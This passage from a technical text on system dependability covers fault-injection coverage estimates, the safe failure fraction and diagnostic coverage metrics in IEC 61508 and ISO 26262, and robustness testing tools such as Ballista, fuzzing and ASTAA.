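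The risk of an uncovered failure equals the risk of losing both units when 0.002(1 − c) = 0.000001, or when coverage is 99.95%. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least that high, testers need 0.9995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which takes about 6,000 activated faults with no escapes. At five minutes per experiment, as in the Delta-4 campaign, this would take three weeks of nonstop testing. If one error escaped, they would need about 9,500 activated faults in total, and if they then fixed the cause, they would have to start counting again. With the 99.55% coverage of the best Delta-4 configuration, this system's risk of an uncovered failure would still be nine times its risk of losing both units.

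### Sampling the right faults

The confidence bound accounts only for chance variation in the sample. It is valid only if testers drew the errors at random from the mix the system will meet in service. If they drew from a different mix, running more experiments will not correct the estimate.

Picking fault locations uniformly at random gives an instruction that runs once the same weight as one that runs a million times. Benso and Di Carlo describe a program that can take either of two branches, A or B. Testers inject 1,000 faults at random locations in its code, but their inputs always send the program through B. About half the faults land in A and look harmless because that code never runs, though they could be disastrous with other inputs. Like Arlat and colleagues, Benso and Di Carlo recommend matching the workload and the faults to actual use. They also admit that they made most of the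 mistakes they list when doing their own research.

Even when testers know how often each situation occurs, they can easily get the weights wrong, because each weight has to be the situation's share of errors, not its share of time. Suppose a controller is idle 90% of the time and busy 10% of the time, and handles 99.9% of errors when idle but only 95% when busy. Weighting these figures by time gives a coverage of 99.4%, but if half of all errors arise when the controller is busy, its true coverage is about 97.5%. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) proves a general version of this result for programs that check other programs. It also shows that the mistake can bias the result in either direction, so the wrongly weighted figure is not a safe lower limit.

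Sampling by frequency will also seldom include a rare fault with terrible consequences. Winter, Sârbu and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Fault Models on Software Robustness Evaluations*, therefore prefer to choose the types of fault that reveal the most weaknesses for the effort. They compared four types on the core of the Windows CE operating system by tampering with device drivers. Flipping bits in the drivers' code exposed crashes involving 92% of the functions that the drivers offer to the operating system. Three ways of corrupting the values passed between drivers and the system exposed no crashes involving those functions, but did expose crashes at other interfaces, where the bit flips found none. This is partly because the bit flips only affected the drivers' own functions. Their approach makes sense for finding defects, but it can't give the probability that a fault in service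 will cause a crash.

### Why bit flips are poor imitations of bugs

Almost every injection tool can flip a bit. Benso and Di Carlo give one good reason for this, which is that radiation flips bits in real chips, and chips become more vulnerable to it as their circuits shrink. They also give a bad reason, which is that a bit flip is the easiest fault to inject, since the tool only has to pause the system, change one value and let it continue.

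Flipping one bit once can't reproduce some software bugs. A programmer who forgets to check whether a reading is out of date, as on tank B, leaves out several instructions, and the omission matters only when a reading is out of date. Madeira, Costa and Vieira (2000), in *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, compared real bugs with the faults that a tool called Xception could inject, and found that the tool could not emulate about 44% of the bugs. They concluded that other tools of the same kind had similar limits.

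Researchers then developed tools that alter a program's code to imitate common programming mistakes. These tools produce more realistic bugs, but many are too obvious. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, argues that injected bugs should resemble the ones that remain in the finished product. If a project's own tests catch a bug every time, its developers would almost certainly have fixed it before release.

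Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues used this idea to check one such tool, G-SWFIT, in *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (2010). They injected over 40,000 bugs into a database system, ran its real test suite about 2 million times, and judged that 15% of the bugs would not realistically have escaped testing. The problem looked much worse in their larger study, *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (2013), which covered three real systems and more than 3.8 million experiments. Regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that nothing has broken, consistently caught up to 72% of the injected bugs.

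Obvious bugs are unlikely to be present in service, so including them will inflate estimated coverage if error handling copes well with them. Natella and colleagues proposed using classification algorithms to remove unrepresentative bugs automatically, which also reduces the number of experiments. Requiring the software to pass its tests with each bug injected is a sensible minimum, but the remaining bugs may still not occur in the same proportions as real ones.

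### Comparing results between systems and laboratories

Popov and Strigini argue that coverage depends on the particular mix of faults and inputs as well as on the mechanism, though people often quote it as a fixed property of the mechanism. If the mix changes, coverage could in principle take any value from 0% to 100%. Such extremes are unlikely, but anyone who applies an old estimate in a new setting needs a reason to think coverage has changed little.

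Coverage estimated in radiation tests should often hold in service, because testers can expose a computer to a stronger dose with the same mix of particles, which makes faults more frequent but doesn't otherwise change them. The estimate may not hold if faults arrive so fast that a second one strikes while the system is still handling the first. Testers can check for this by measuring how long the system takes to handle a fault.

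For software bugs, the argument is much weaker. Suppose a buyer injects the same standard bugs into two competing products, and product X tolerates more of them than product Y. Each product also has its own real bugs, which may be nothing like the standard ones. Popov and Strigini see no general reason why the ranking should carry over to the real bugs. They think a buyer could still use such a test as a minimum standard and reject any product that fails to tolerate certain basic faults.

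Laboratories can also get different results from the same fault. In *Comparing and Validating Measurements of Dependability Attributes*, Skarin, Barbosa and Karlsson used three techniques to inject the same 1,000 register errors and 1,000 memory errors into an electronic brake controller. Each memory error had the same outcome with all three techniques. For the register errors, the outcomes matched in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on which two techniques they compared.

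Most of the differences arose because a corrupted address made the program read uninitialized memory, so the outcome depended on what that memory contained. One technique also needed extra code on the controller, which filled some of this memory before the brake program started. Another used software breakpoints, which increased the number of instructions a program executed by well under 1% on average, but by 187% in the worst case.

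These differences had little effect on the overall results. The share of register errors that corrupted the controller's output was 76.4%, 75.5% and 77.5% with the three techniques. This agreement is reassuring, but Skarin and colleagues used the same errors, program and definitions throughout, which separate laboratories rarely do.

Laboratories may use different denominators when they calculate coverage. For the brake controller, Skarin and colleagues injected each error just before the program read the affected location, so that few errors would go unused. In a second set of experiments, on an operating system, they chose instructions at random and discarded the experiments that never reached the chosen instruction, which were about half of the total. In the MARS experiments, up to 42% of the software injections had no observable effect, and Arlat and colleagues removed these before comparing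 techniques. A laboratory that kept such cases and counted them as successes would report higher coverage for the same system.

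## Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction in safety standards

Safety standards prescribe formulas for coverage, so laboratories have less freedom to choose their own denominators. The formulas in IEC 61508 use failure rates, which engineers usually express in FIT ("failures in time"), the number of failures per billion hours.

### Splitting a failure rate

IEC 61508 sorts a part's random hardware failures into the three groups in the earlier failure-rate table: safe, *dangerous detected* (DD) and *dangerous undetected* (DU). A safe failure typically causes a false alarm or a needless shutdown, while a dangerous one would stop the safety function from working when needed. "Detected" means automatic diagnostics reveal the failure.

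The two metrics are ratios of these rates:

Diagnostic coverage = DD / (DD + DU)

Safe failure fraction = (safe + DD) / (safe + DD + DU)

The pressure sensor in that table had 250 FIT of safe failures, 497 FIT of dangerous detected failures and 253 FIT of dangerous undetected failures. Its diagnostic coverage is 497/750, or 66%, and its safe failure fraction is 747/1,000, or 75%.

The same failure can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry, gives the example of a shutdown valve that loses its hydraulic supply. Losing pressure is dangerous if the valve needs it to close, but safe if the pressure was holding the valve open. A supplier can't know the safe failure fraction of such a part without knowing how the buyer will use it.

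Counting detected dangerous failures as harmless also assumes that repair starts immediately and that other measures keep the plant safe in the meantime, according to *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2006). For example, if a system normally shuts down when two of its three sensors report danger and one sensor fails, it can switch to shutting down when either of the other two reports danger.

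The line between detected and undetected failures is also sometimes unclear. Some plants automatically move shutdown valves a short distance to check that they haven't seized. Lundteigen and Rausand ask whether this test is a diagnostic if it happens every week, and whether it still is at every two months. If it counts as one, the failures it reveals move from DU to DD and the safe failure fraction rises, even though a valve could be stuck for weeks before anyone knew.

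### How the fraction limits the safety integrity level

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the most demanding. For a function that acts often or continuously, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 to 10,000 FIT, and each further level divides these limits by ten. SIL 3, for example, covers 10 to 100 FIT. The limits apply to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, so each part can account for only a share of the total.

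The standard also has *architectural constraints*, which cap the level a design can qualify for, however low its calculated failure rate. The usual method, Route 1H, bases the cap on the safe failure fraction, the amount of redundancy and the type of part.

*Hardware fault tolerance* measures redundancy as the number of dangerous failures a group of parts can have while still doing its job. A single sensor has a tolerance of 0. Two sensors have a tolerance of 1 if either can trigger a shutdown on its own, and so do three sensors if any two together can trigger it.

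A part is *type A* if its failure modes are well defined, its behavior under fault is completely known, and dependable data support its claimed rates of dangerous failure. Any other part is *type B*. Valves are often type A, while parts that contain application software are often type B. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a set of lecture slides, give the maximum level for each combination:

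| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerance 0 | Type A, tolerance 1 | Type A, tolerance 2 | Type B, tolerance 0 | Type B, tolerance 1 | Type B, tolerance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

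If the pressure sensor is type B, its safe failure fraction of 75% limits it to SIL 1 when used alone. A plant that needs SIL 2 must add a second sensor or buy a single sensor with a safe failure fraction of at least 90%. Engineers check the sensors, the logic and the valves separately, and the lowest of the three results sets the maximum SIL for the whole function.

### The equivalent metrics for cars

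ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses two metrics in place of the safe failure fraction. The first concerns faults that can cause a dangerous failure on their own, either because no safety mechanism covers the part (*single-point faults*) or because the mechanism misses them (*residual faults*). The second concerns *latent faults*, which do no harm until another fault occurs and which neither the car nor its driver detects before then. A typical example is a failed monitoring circuit. The car drives normally, but nothing will react if the monitored part also fails.

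Single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual) / total

Latent fault metric = 1 − latent / (total − single-point − residual)

The total is the failure rate of all safety-related hardware, including safe faults. The targets depend on the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. ASIL A has no targets, and those for ASIL B are recommendations.

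| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Suppose a brake controller has a total failure rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 8 FIT are single-point or residual faults and 120 FIT are latent. Its single-point fault metric is 99.2%, which meets the ASIL D target, but its latent fault metric is 1 − 120/992, or about 88%, which meets only the ASIL C target. Its designers could raise the latent fault metric enough for ASIL D by having the car test the monitoring circuit at every start.

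ISO 26262 also limits the absolute rate of dangerous failures, to below 10 FIT at ASIL D. As in IEC 61508, a high proportion of safe or detected failures can't make up for a dangerous failure rate above the limit.

### Where fault injection supplies the evidence

Most inputs to these formulas come from FMEA tables, failure rate handbooks and field records, but fault injection can supply the detection rates. IEC 61508 lists "fault insertion testing" among its techniques for validating a finished system. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection for checking hardware safety mechanisms, most strongly at ASIL C and D.

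Testers measure the detection rate for each failure mode and then weight it by how often that mode occurs. If dangerous failure mode i has failure rate λᵢ and the diagnostics catch a share cᵢ of its occurrences, then

Diagnostic coverage = Σ λᵢcᵢ / Σ λᵢ

The pressure sensor's dangerous failure modes are sticking (200 FIT, 50% detected), losing the signal (300 FIT, 99% detected) and reading too low (250 FIT, 40% detected). Weighting these detection percentages by failure rate gives the 66% above.

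If injection tests show that the diagnostics catch only 20% of stuck readings, not 50%, the rate of undetected dangerous failures rises by nearly a quarter, from 253 to 313 FIT, and diagnostic coverage falls to 58%. But the safe failure fraction falls only to 69%, which is in the same band of the table and still allows SIL 1 for the sensor. Because the bands are so wide, the test result affects the calculated failure rate more than the cap.

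Fault injection can also test the assumption that detecting a fault leads to a response. The earlier frozen-sensor test does this by timing the command to close the valve. To test for latent faults, the tester disables the monitoring circuit and sees whether the next start-up check reports it.

### How needless shutdowns improve the score

The main objection to the safe failure fraction is that it can rise without any gain in safety, and can be low for a very safe part. Compare three parts, with rates in FIT:

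| Part | Safe | DD | DU | Diagnostic coverage | Safe failure fraction | Cap for a single type B part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 80% | SIL 1 |
| Original with extra shutdowns | 600 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 90% | SIL 2 |
| Better built | 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% | 50% | None |

The second part is identical to the first except for an additional 500 FIT of failures that cause needless shutdowns. It is no better at detecting dangerous failures, but the maximum SIL it can claim rises by one level. The third part has 10 FIT of undetected dangerous failures, a tenth of the rate for the other two. That rate is within the range for SIL 3, but Route 1H doesn't allow the part to claim any SIL on its own.

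For protective equipment that rarely has to act, the usual measure of risk is the average probability that it will fail when needed. For a single part, this probability is roughly the DU rate multiplied by half the time between manual tests. With yearly tests, the probability is about 0.00044 for the first two parts and 0.000044 for the third. The rate of safe failures doesn't affect this calculation.

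Needless shutdowns can make a plant more dangerous. Hauge and colleagues point out that each one requires a restart, which can be hazardous, and Lundteigen and Rausand add that false alarms reduce people's confidence in alarms.

In their 2006 paper, Lundteigen and Rausand suggested replacing the safe failure fraction with a *diagnostic failure fraction*, DD / (safe + DD + DU). The three parts would score 60%, 30% and 25%, so extra shutdowns would lower the score, but the better-built part would still come last. The new metric would also not reflect a real improvement. If half of the original part's undetected dangerous failures were made safe by a design change, it would have 150 FIT of safe failures, 300 of DD and 50 of DU. Its diagnostic failure fraction would stay at 60%, while its safe failure fraction would rise to 90%. However, adding 500 FIT of needless shutdowns to the original part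 would also raise its safe failure fraction to 90%.

*I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip company Analog Devices, makes a similar comparison. One design uses expensive, reliable components and has a dangerous failure rate of 50 FIT with no diagnostics. Another uses cheap components with a rate of 5,000 FIT, but its diagnostics catch 99% of the failures, leaving 50 FIT undetected. Only the second meets the 99% requirement for a single SIL 3 part. The first would need added diagnostics or redundancy to comply, and the engineer doubts that the benefit is worth the extra complexity.

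The engineer asked people on LinkedIn which design they would prefer, and the 58 votes split evenly. Seven of the ten voters who belonged to the IEC working group responsible for the standard chose the reliable design without diagnostics. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it suggests that even some of the standard's maintainers doubt the metric.

The same post describes how one component can dominate the fraction. Suppose a chip's memory has 1,000 FIT of random bit errors, and an error-correcting code leaves only 1 FIT dangerous and undetected. The rest of the chip adds 9 FIT of dangerous failures and has no diagnostics. The chip's safe failure fraction is 999/1,009, or slightly over 99%. Without the memory, the rate of dangerous undetected failures would fall from 10 FIT to 9, but the safe failure fraction would be zero.

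Two academic analyses reached similarly negative conclusions. Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, modeled the types of system where the constraint should most affect the rate of hazardous events. They found that it improved safety negligibly in some cases and reduced it by more than a negligible amount in others, and they recommended suspending it. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, used examples from offshore oil and gas and judged the safe failure fraction an unnecessary concept, but accepted that some limits on architecture may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures.

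### Protection against optimistic data

According to Lundteigen and Rausand's slides, the cap is meant to stop designers from using overly optimistic figures to justify architectures that are too simple. Hauge and colleagues report that the failure rates manufacturers predict are often at least ten times lower than those operators have seen. They blame misclassified failures, overestimated diagnostic coverage and the omission of failures that manufacturers attribute to how customers use the equipment.

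A ratio does offer some protection against errors in the failure rates. Suppose the better-built part's real rates are ten times the manufacturer's figures, at 50, 50 and 100 FIT. It then has the same rate of dangerous undetected failures as the original part, but its safe failure fraction is still 50%, because multiplying every rate by ten doesn't change the ratio. A cap based on this fraction would limit the part whether or not the manufacturer's figures were right.

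But using the ratio does not prevent manufacturers from overstating diagnostic coverage. If the original part's manufacturer claims that diagnostics catch 350 FIT of its dangerous failures instead of 300, the part's safe failure fraction rises to 90% and its cap rises to SIL 2. Overstating coverage by these 12.5 percentage points is much easier than adding 500 FIT of needless shutdowns and raises the fraction by the same amount.

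The concern about bad data is therefore a good reason to require redundancy, but a weaker reason to base the requirement on the safe failure fraction. A standard can require a second sensor at a given level regardless of the first sensor's fraction. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, did this for sensors and valves. The Analog Devices engineer concedes that simple rules that cover every case are hard to write, and that the fraction may be a good compromise even if it is sometimes flawed.

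### The 2010 changes and the current revision

The first edition of IEC 61508 put almost no limit on what could count as a safe failure. A manufacturer could add a feature unrelated to the safety function, count its failures as safe, and so raise the safe failure fraction. The second edition, from 2010, prevented this by excluding failures that have no effect on the safety function and failures of components that play no part in it. Hauge and colleagues' method already left out such failures.

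This change doesn't affect the three-part comparison. A needless shutdown affects the safety function, so the 500 FIT of extra shutdowns would still count.

The 2010 edition also added Route 2H, which sets the minimum redundancy without using the safe failure fraction. According to the Analog Devices engineer, it was one outcome of a debate in the IEC 61508 committee around 2008. Designers can use it only if they have extensive field data on the part, and they must state both the failure rate and how confident they are in it. These requirements address the problem of optimistic data, but they rule out the route for new electronic modules, which have no field history. The engineer adds that the route's redundancy requirements are hard to meet in robots, where space, weight and cost matter.

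A third edition is close to completion. The draft of Part 2 that IEC (2025) circulated for a vote kept both the tables of maximum integrity levels and the annex on calculating the safe failure fraction. Voting on the final text closed on November 13, 2026, according to the status page for IEC (2026), which still listed the edition as in development. IEC's summary of the main changes includes new requirements for diagnostic functions and common cause failures, but no changes to the safe failure fraction. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its page *Standards Development*. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force.

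### Why software bugs get no percentage

None of these metrics covers systematic faults such as software bugs. The introduction to the second edition, IEC (2010), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and the 2025 draft repeats this.

The missing check in controller B's program, for example, has no failure rate of its own. How often it causes a failure depends on how often a cable breaks or a reading stops for some other reason, which varies from plant to plant. To calculate a safe failure fraction for software, engineers would need a list of its remaining bugs with a rate for each, but they would normally fix any bug they could list.

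Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. If a plant installs two copies of controller B, each with its own sensor and each able to close the valve, the hardware fault tolerance is 1, which raises the hardware cap by one level. But if a fire burns through both sensor cables, both programs will keep using their last readings and the tank will overflow.

The standard gives each part a *systematic capability*, a grade from 1 to 4, instead of a failure rate. The grade depends mainly on the techniques the developers used to avoid and control mistakes, and the standard calls for more rigorous techniques at higher grades. A part normally needs a grade of 3 for use in a SIL 3 function. If the developers meet all the requirements, the standard lets them claim that the function achieves its target failure rate, even though nobody has measured how often bugs make it fail.

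Ladkin gave this approach qualified support in a mailing list message that Olwen (2020) quoted. He agreed that code from a team that used rigorous languages and verified compilers deserves more trust than code from a random, unsupervised contractor. But he was wary of the standard because it records whether developers used a technique, not how or why. Two teams can therefore earn the same grade with very different software. Olwen was harsher and complained of a "tick the boxes" mentality among engineers, who ignore whether a practice suits the job.

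Hauge and colleagues think engineers should try to quantify systematic failures, because these can be the largest contributor to risk and because failure rates from field records already include some of them, since operators record failures whatever the cause. In their method, the dangerous undetected (DU) failure rate includes systematic failures that manual tests can reveal. The method then adds a separate probability for failures that only a real emergency would reveal. One of their examples is a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port. This test can't reveal that the main ports are blocked.

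This can change which part looks best. Suppose the probability of a failure that only an emergency would reveal is 0.0005 for both the original part and the better-built one. With yearly manual tests, their total probabilities of failing when needed are about 0.00094 and 0.00054. The better-built part is now less than twice as safe as the original, rather than ten times as safe, and testing it more often would hardly help. But estimating the 0.0005 requires evidence. Operators of gas detectors can use years of field records, while a newly written program has none.

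## Testing software with exceptional inputs

Testers can give a new program bad inputs and see what it does, even though nobody can assign a failure rate to its bugs. An *exceptional input* is invalid, extreme or outside the range the designers specified, such as a negative length or a reference to a deleted file. A program's *robustness* is how well it works with such inputs or under stressful conditions.

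Robustness testing is good at finding omissions like the missing check in controller B. Many developers judge their tests by *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests run, but B's tests could run every line without revealing that the check is missing. In a blog post, *Mutation Testing* (2016), the safety engineer Philip Koopman writes that software typically isn't robust unless someone has done robustness testing on it.

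### How Ballista generates tests

Automated testing tools normally need a specification of what a function should do, but off-the-shelf software often comes without one. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) describes Ballista, a tool that needs only the data types of the function's parameters. The researchers tried it on POSIX, a standard set of functions that Unix-like operating systems provide to programs.

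The team tested 233 POSIX functions, which use only 20 data types. They wrote a short list of test values for each type, 190 values in all. The list for integers, for example, includes 0, 1, −1 and the largest possible integer.

The function `read` copies data from a file into memory, and has three parameters:

| Parameter | Test values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| File | 13 | File open for reading; file open for writing; file deleted after opening; −1 |
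| Memory address | 15 | Valid blocks of various sizes; address 0; memory the program has already released |
| Length | 16 | 0; 1; −1; largest integer |

Ballista tries every combination, which makes 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. For each test, it sets up the conditions (for instance by creating a file and then deleting it), calls the function once and cleans up. It can test `write` with no extra work, because the parameters have the same types. Seven functions had more than 5,000 combinations, so Ballista ran a sample of 5,000 for each. Testing all the functions took about three hours.

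The lists include valid values because one bad parameter can hide another. On several systems, `write` returns normally whenever the length is zero, even if the address is invalid. The bad address causes a crash only when the length is valid.

In Ballista, a function passes a test if it "doesn't crash, doesn't hang". Ballista uses the operating system to detect whether the test program ended abnormally, and a timer to catch hangs. Testers can apply this rule to almost any function without knowing what it is for, but a function that returns a wrong answer will also pass.

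### The CRASH scale

Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, had already defined a scale for the severity of these failures:

| Class | Effect of the call |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The operating system crashes or hangs, or several programs fail |
| Restart | The program that made the call hangs, and someone has to restart it |
| Abort | The program that made the call ends abnormally |
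| Silent | The call returns no error code when it should |
| Hindering | The call returns a misleading error code |

The classes are ordered from most to least severe for an ordinary workstation, but the order can differ for other systems. In a fault-tolerant system, a Silent failure may be worse than an Abort, because designers usually assume that a failing part will stop quickly and visibly so that a spare can take over.

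Koopman and colleagues compared five operating systems, including QNX and FTX, which ran on high-availability computers. QNX had many Aborts. FTX was much more robust overall but had some Silent failures, so a buyer who cared mainly about those would have done better with QNX. The researchers therefore reported each class of failure separately instead of combining them into a single score.

### What the 1998 tests found

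Ballista found failures in 42% to 63% of the functions on each of ten operating systems. On three of the systems, one function could crash the whole computer.

Some functions have far more tests than others, because each extra parameter multiplies the number of tests. Suppose one function fails all 9 of its tests and another fails 312 out of 3,120. Pooling the tests gives a failure rate of about 10%, which barely reflects the function that failed every test. Kropp and colleagues instead *normalized* the results by calculating each function's failure rate and averaging the rates, which gives 55% in this example.

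Normalizing can change the ranking. The table shows five of the ten systems, with pooled rates calculated from the published counts. Neither rate includes system crashes.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with a failure | Pooled failure rate | Normalized failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 42% | 18.1% | 9.99% |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 45% | 18.6% | 12.54% |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 42% | 16.5% | 12.62% |
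| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 45% | 16.6% | 14.55% |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 63% | 30.6% | 22.69% |

AIX had the lowest normalized failure rate of the ten systems, although Irix and SunOS failed a smaller share of their tests. The systems offered different numbers of functions, so the averages do not cover exactly the same set.

The normalized rate for AIX is the probability of failure if someone picks a function at random and then picks its inputs at random from Ballista's lists. Real programs use some functions far more than others and seldom pass them released memory, so the rate does not mean that one call in ten fails in normal use. The rate also depends on the lists, and adding more valid memory addresses to them would probably lower it without any change to the operating system.

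The failure rate also does not measure the number of bugs, since one missing check can make thousands of tests fail. Kropp and colleagues argue that users care less about the number of bugs than about how likely they are to trigger a failure. They suggest using the rates mainly to compare systems.

How well an operating system handles bad inputs can depend on the type of function being tested. In *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and DeVale (2000) ran over two million tests on six versions of Windows and similar tests on Linux. Very simple programs could completely crash Windows 95, 98 and CE, but the researchers saw no such crashes on Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux. Linux handled bad inputs to operating system calls better than Windows NT and 2000 did, but it did worse than them with the standard C library.

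### Finding silent failures by comparing systems

The 1998 version of Ballista could not detect Silent failures, in which a call returns normally although its inputs should have produced an error. Detecting one requires knowing that those inputs should have produced an error. The 1997 study included a search of its test log for such cases, which was feasible because the study covered only a handful of functions. Doing the same for 233 functions would have required detailed information about each one, which Ballista's designers had wanted to avoid.

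Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, estimated the number of Silent failures by comparing how 15 operating systems responded to the same tests, so they didn't need to specify the right answers in advance. Suppose a Ballista test tries to read from a file that is open only for writing. If one system returns an error code and another reports success, the second has probably failed silently.

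| Response to exceptional inputs | Share of tests, lowest to highest system |
|---|---|
| Error code | 55% to 76% |
| Abnormal termination | 18% to 33% |
| No indication of error | 6% to 19% |

These shares are not comparable with the 1998 failure rates, which also covered tests where every input was valid.

Comparing systems will miss a Silent failure that occurs in all of them, which is more likely if they share code. It can also produce false alarms, because a standard may allow more than one response, or the system that returned an error may be the one that was wrong. The 6% to 19% range is therefore only an estimate.

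### When aborting is the right response

Some vendors did not accept that an Abort was the operating system's fault. Koopman and colleagues write that QNX, in its testing, had treated such problems as bugs in the calling application, and they concede that this is true "from a certain point of view". A program that passes an invalid address does have a bug. Stopping the program immediately shows the developer where the bug is and keeps the program from continuing with bad data.

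It is hard to keep some functions from failing on exceptional inputs. `longjmp`, which moves execution to another point in a program, failed every test on one system. The POSIX standard doesn't require it to recover from an invalid destination.

But a program that receives an error code can still stop if that is best, or it can switch to a backup or close a valve first. A program that aborts can do neither, so something outside it has to keep the system safe. If the gas vessel's controller aborts while the inlet valve is open, the valve may stay open unless a separate device closes it. Ballista tests one function at a time, and Kropp and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of a system might deal adequately with the failures Ballista finds.

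The vendors' argument works only for failures that somebody or something notices. It is no defense of Silent failures.

### Random inputs

Ballista's test values come from its developers' experience of what tends to go wrong. *Fuzzing* uses random inputs instead, so it can find problems that nobody thought of. According to the thesis *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), programmers using punch cards in the 1950s already knew that random inputs could reveal bugs.

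Fuzz testing takes its name from a project that began during a thunderstorm in 1988, when a researcher was using a university computer over a phone line. Noise on the line added stray characters to the commands, and some programs crashed. Miller, Fredriksen and So then wrote a program called fuzz to produce random characters, and fed up to 100,000 at a time to standard Unix programs such as editors and compilers (*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, 1989). They tested 88 programs, though not all on every version of Unix. On each version, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs tested crashed or hung. Like Ballista, the tests did not check whether the output was correct.

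Many of the bugs were simple omissions. *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter on this series of studies, gives an example from the citation program bibtex. A loop reads text until it finds a space, and if there is none, it runs past the end of the text into other memory. The chapter also lists ineffective error handlers among the causes of crashes.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment with the same basic technique. The failure rates were 12% on Linux (9 of 74 programs), 16% on macOS (12 of 76) and 19% on FreeBSD (15 of 78). Earlier studies had found 9% on Linux in 1995 and 7% on macOS in 2006. The increases may not mean much, because the numbers are small and the sets of programs differed. But thirty years of better tools had not eliminated the bugs that testing with random characters can find.

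In the 2020 study, programs written in the newer language Rust were no more reliable than those written in C, according to Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that summarizes software research. Some types of error from the earlier studies had disappeared, including division by zero.

### Fuzzing guided by code coverage

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose an image viewer rejects any file that doesn't start with four specific bytes. A random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing this check.

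*Coverage-guided* fuzzers observe which code each input reaches. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, a set of slides, explains how the widely used fuzzer AFL does this. AFL adds instructions to the program that record each move from one code location to another. It then makes random changes to existing inputs and keeps any changed input that causes a move not yet recorded.

If the image viewer checks its four bytes one at a time, a file with the right first byte gets slightly further than the others. AFL keeps this file and makes more changes to it. If AFL changed only the next byte each time, it would need an average of 256 attempts per byte, or about 1,000 in total. It also changes other parts of the file, so it needs more, but still far fewer than 4.3 billion. The method helps less if the viewer compares all four bytes in one step, because a file with three correct bytes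 then gets no further than a file with none.

Using coverage to guide testing has the same limitation as using it to measure testing, because a missing check has no code to cover. AFL may therefore discard an input that comes close to exposing the missing check.

The choice of inputs can also change testers' conclusions about what to fix. In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy corrupted values passing between Windows CE .NET and three device drivers. They flipped bits, substituted random values, or substituted values chosen by data type, as Ballista does. For each driver they calculated *diffusion*, the sum of the estimated probabilities that an error in each of the driver's services will cause a failure. The figures below count only failures that crashed or hung the operating system.

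| Driver | Bit flips | Values by data type | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| Ethernet | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Flash disk | 1.86 | 0.63 | 0.29 |

A team using bit flips would have started with the disk driver, which a team using random values or values chosen by data type would have left until last. Bit flips took the most time, requiring 2,362 tests for the serial driver compared with 397 for values chosen by data type. Johansson and colleagues found that random values were easy to implement but less precise, and recommended combining them with bit flips.

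### Testing robots and autonomous vehicles

Ballista calls one function and records what happens. This doesn't work well for a robot, which has to start up, build a picture of its surroundings and keep adjusting its movements to sensor readings. If a tester replaces the readings with invented ones, the robot's movements no longer affect what it senses, and the test stops being realistic.

Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, adapted Ballista's method to autonomous systems. Their tool, ASTAA, intercepts messages between a robot's components and changes selected fields, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, it might replace the speed in every message with infinity for two seconds. Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles. They analyzed more than 150 bugs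 from 11 projects.

Of the 133 bugs that could be classified this way, 74 appeared only if other messages first put the robot in the right state or kept it running after the bad value arrived. One vehicle could break its speed limit only in reverse. Its program compared the speed with the limit without removing the minus sign, so it would have treated −20 as below a limit of 10.

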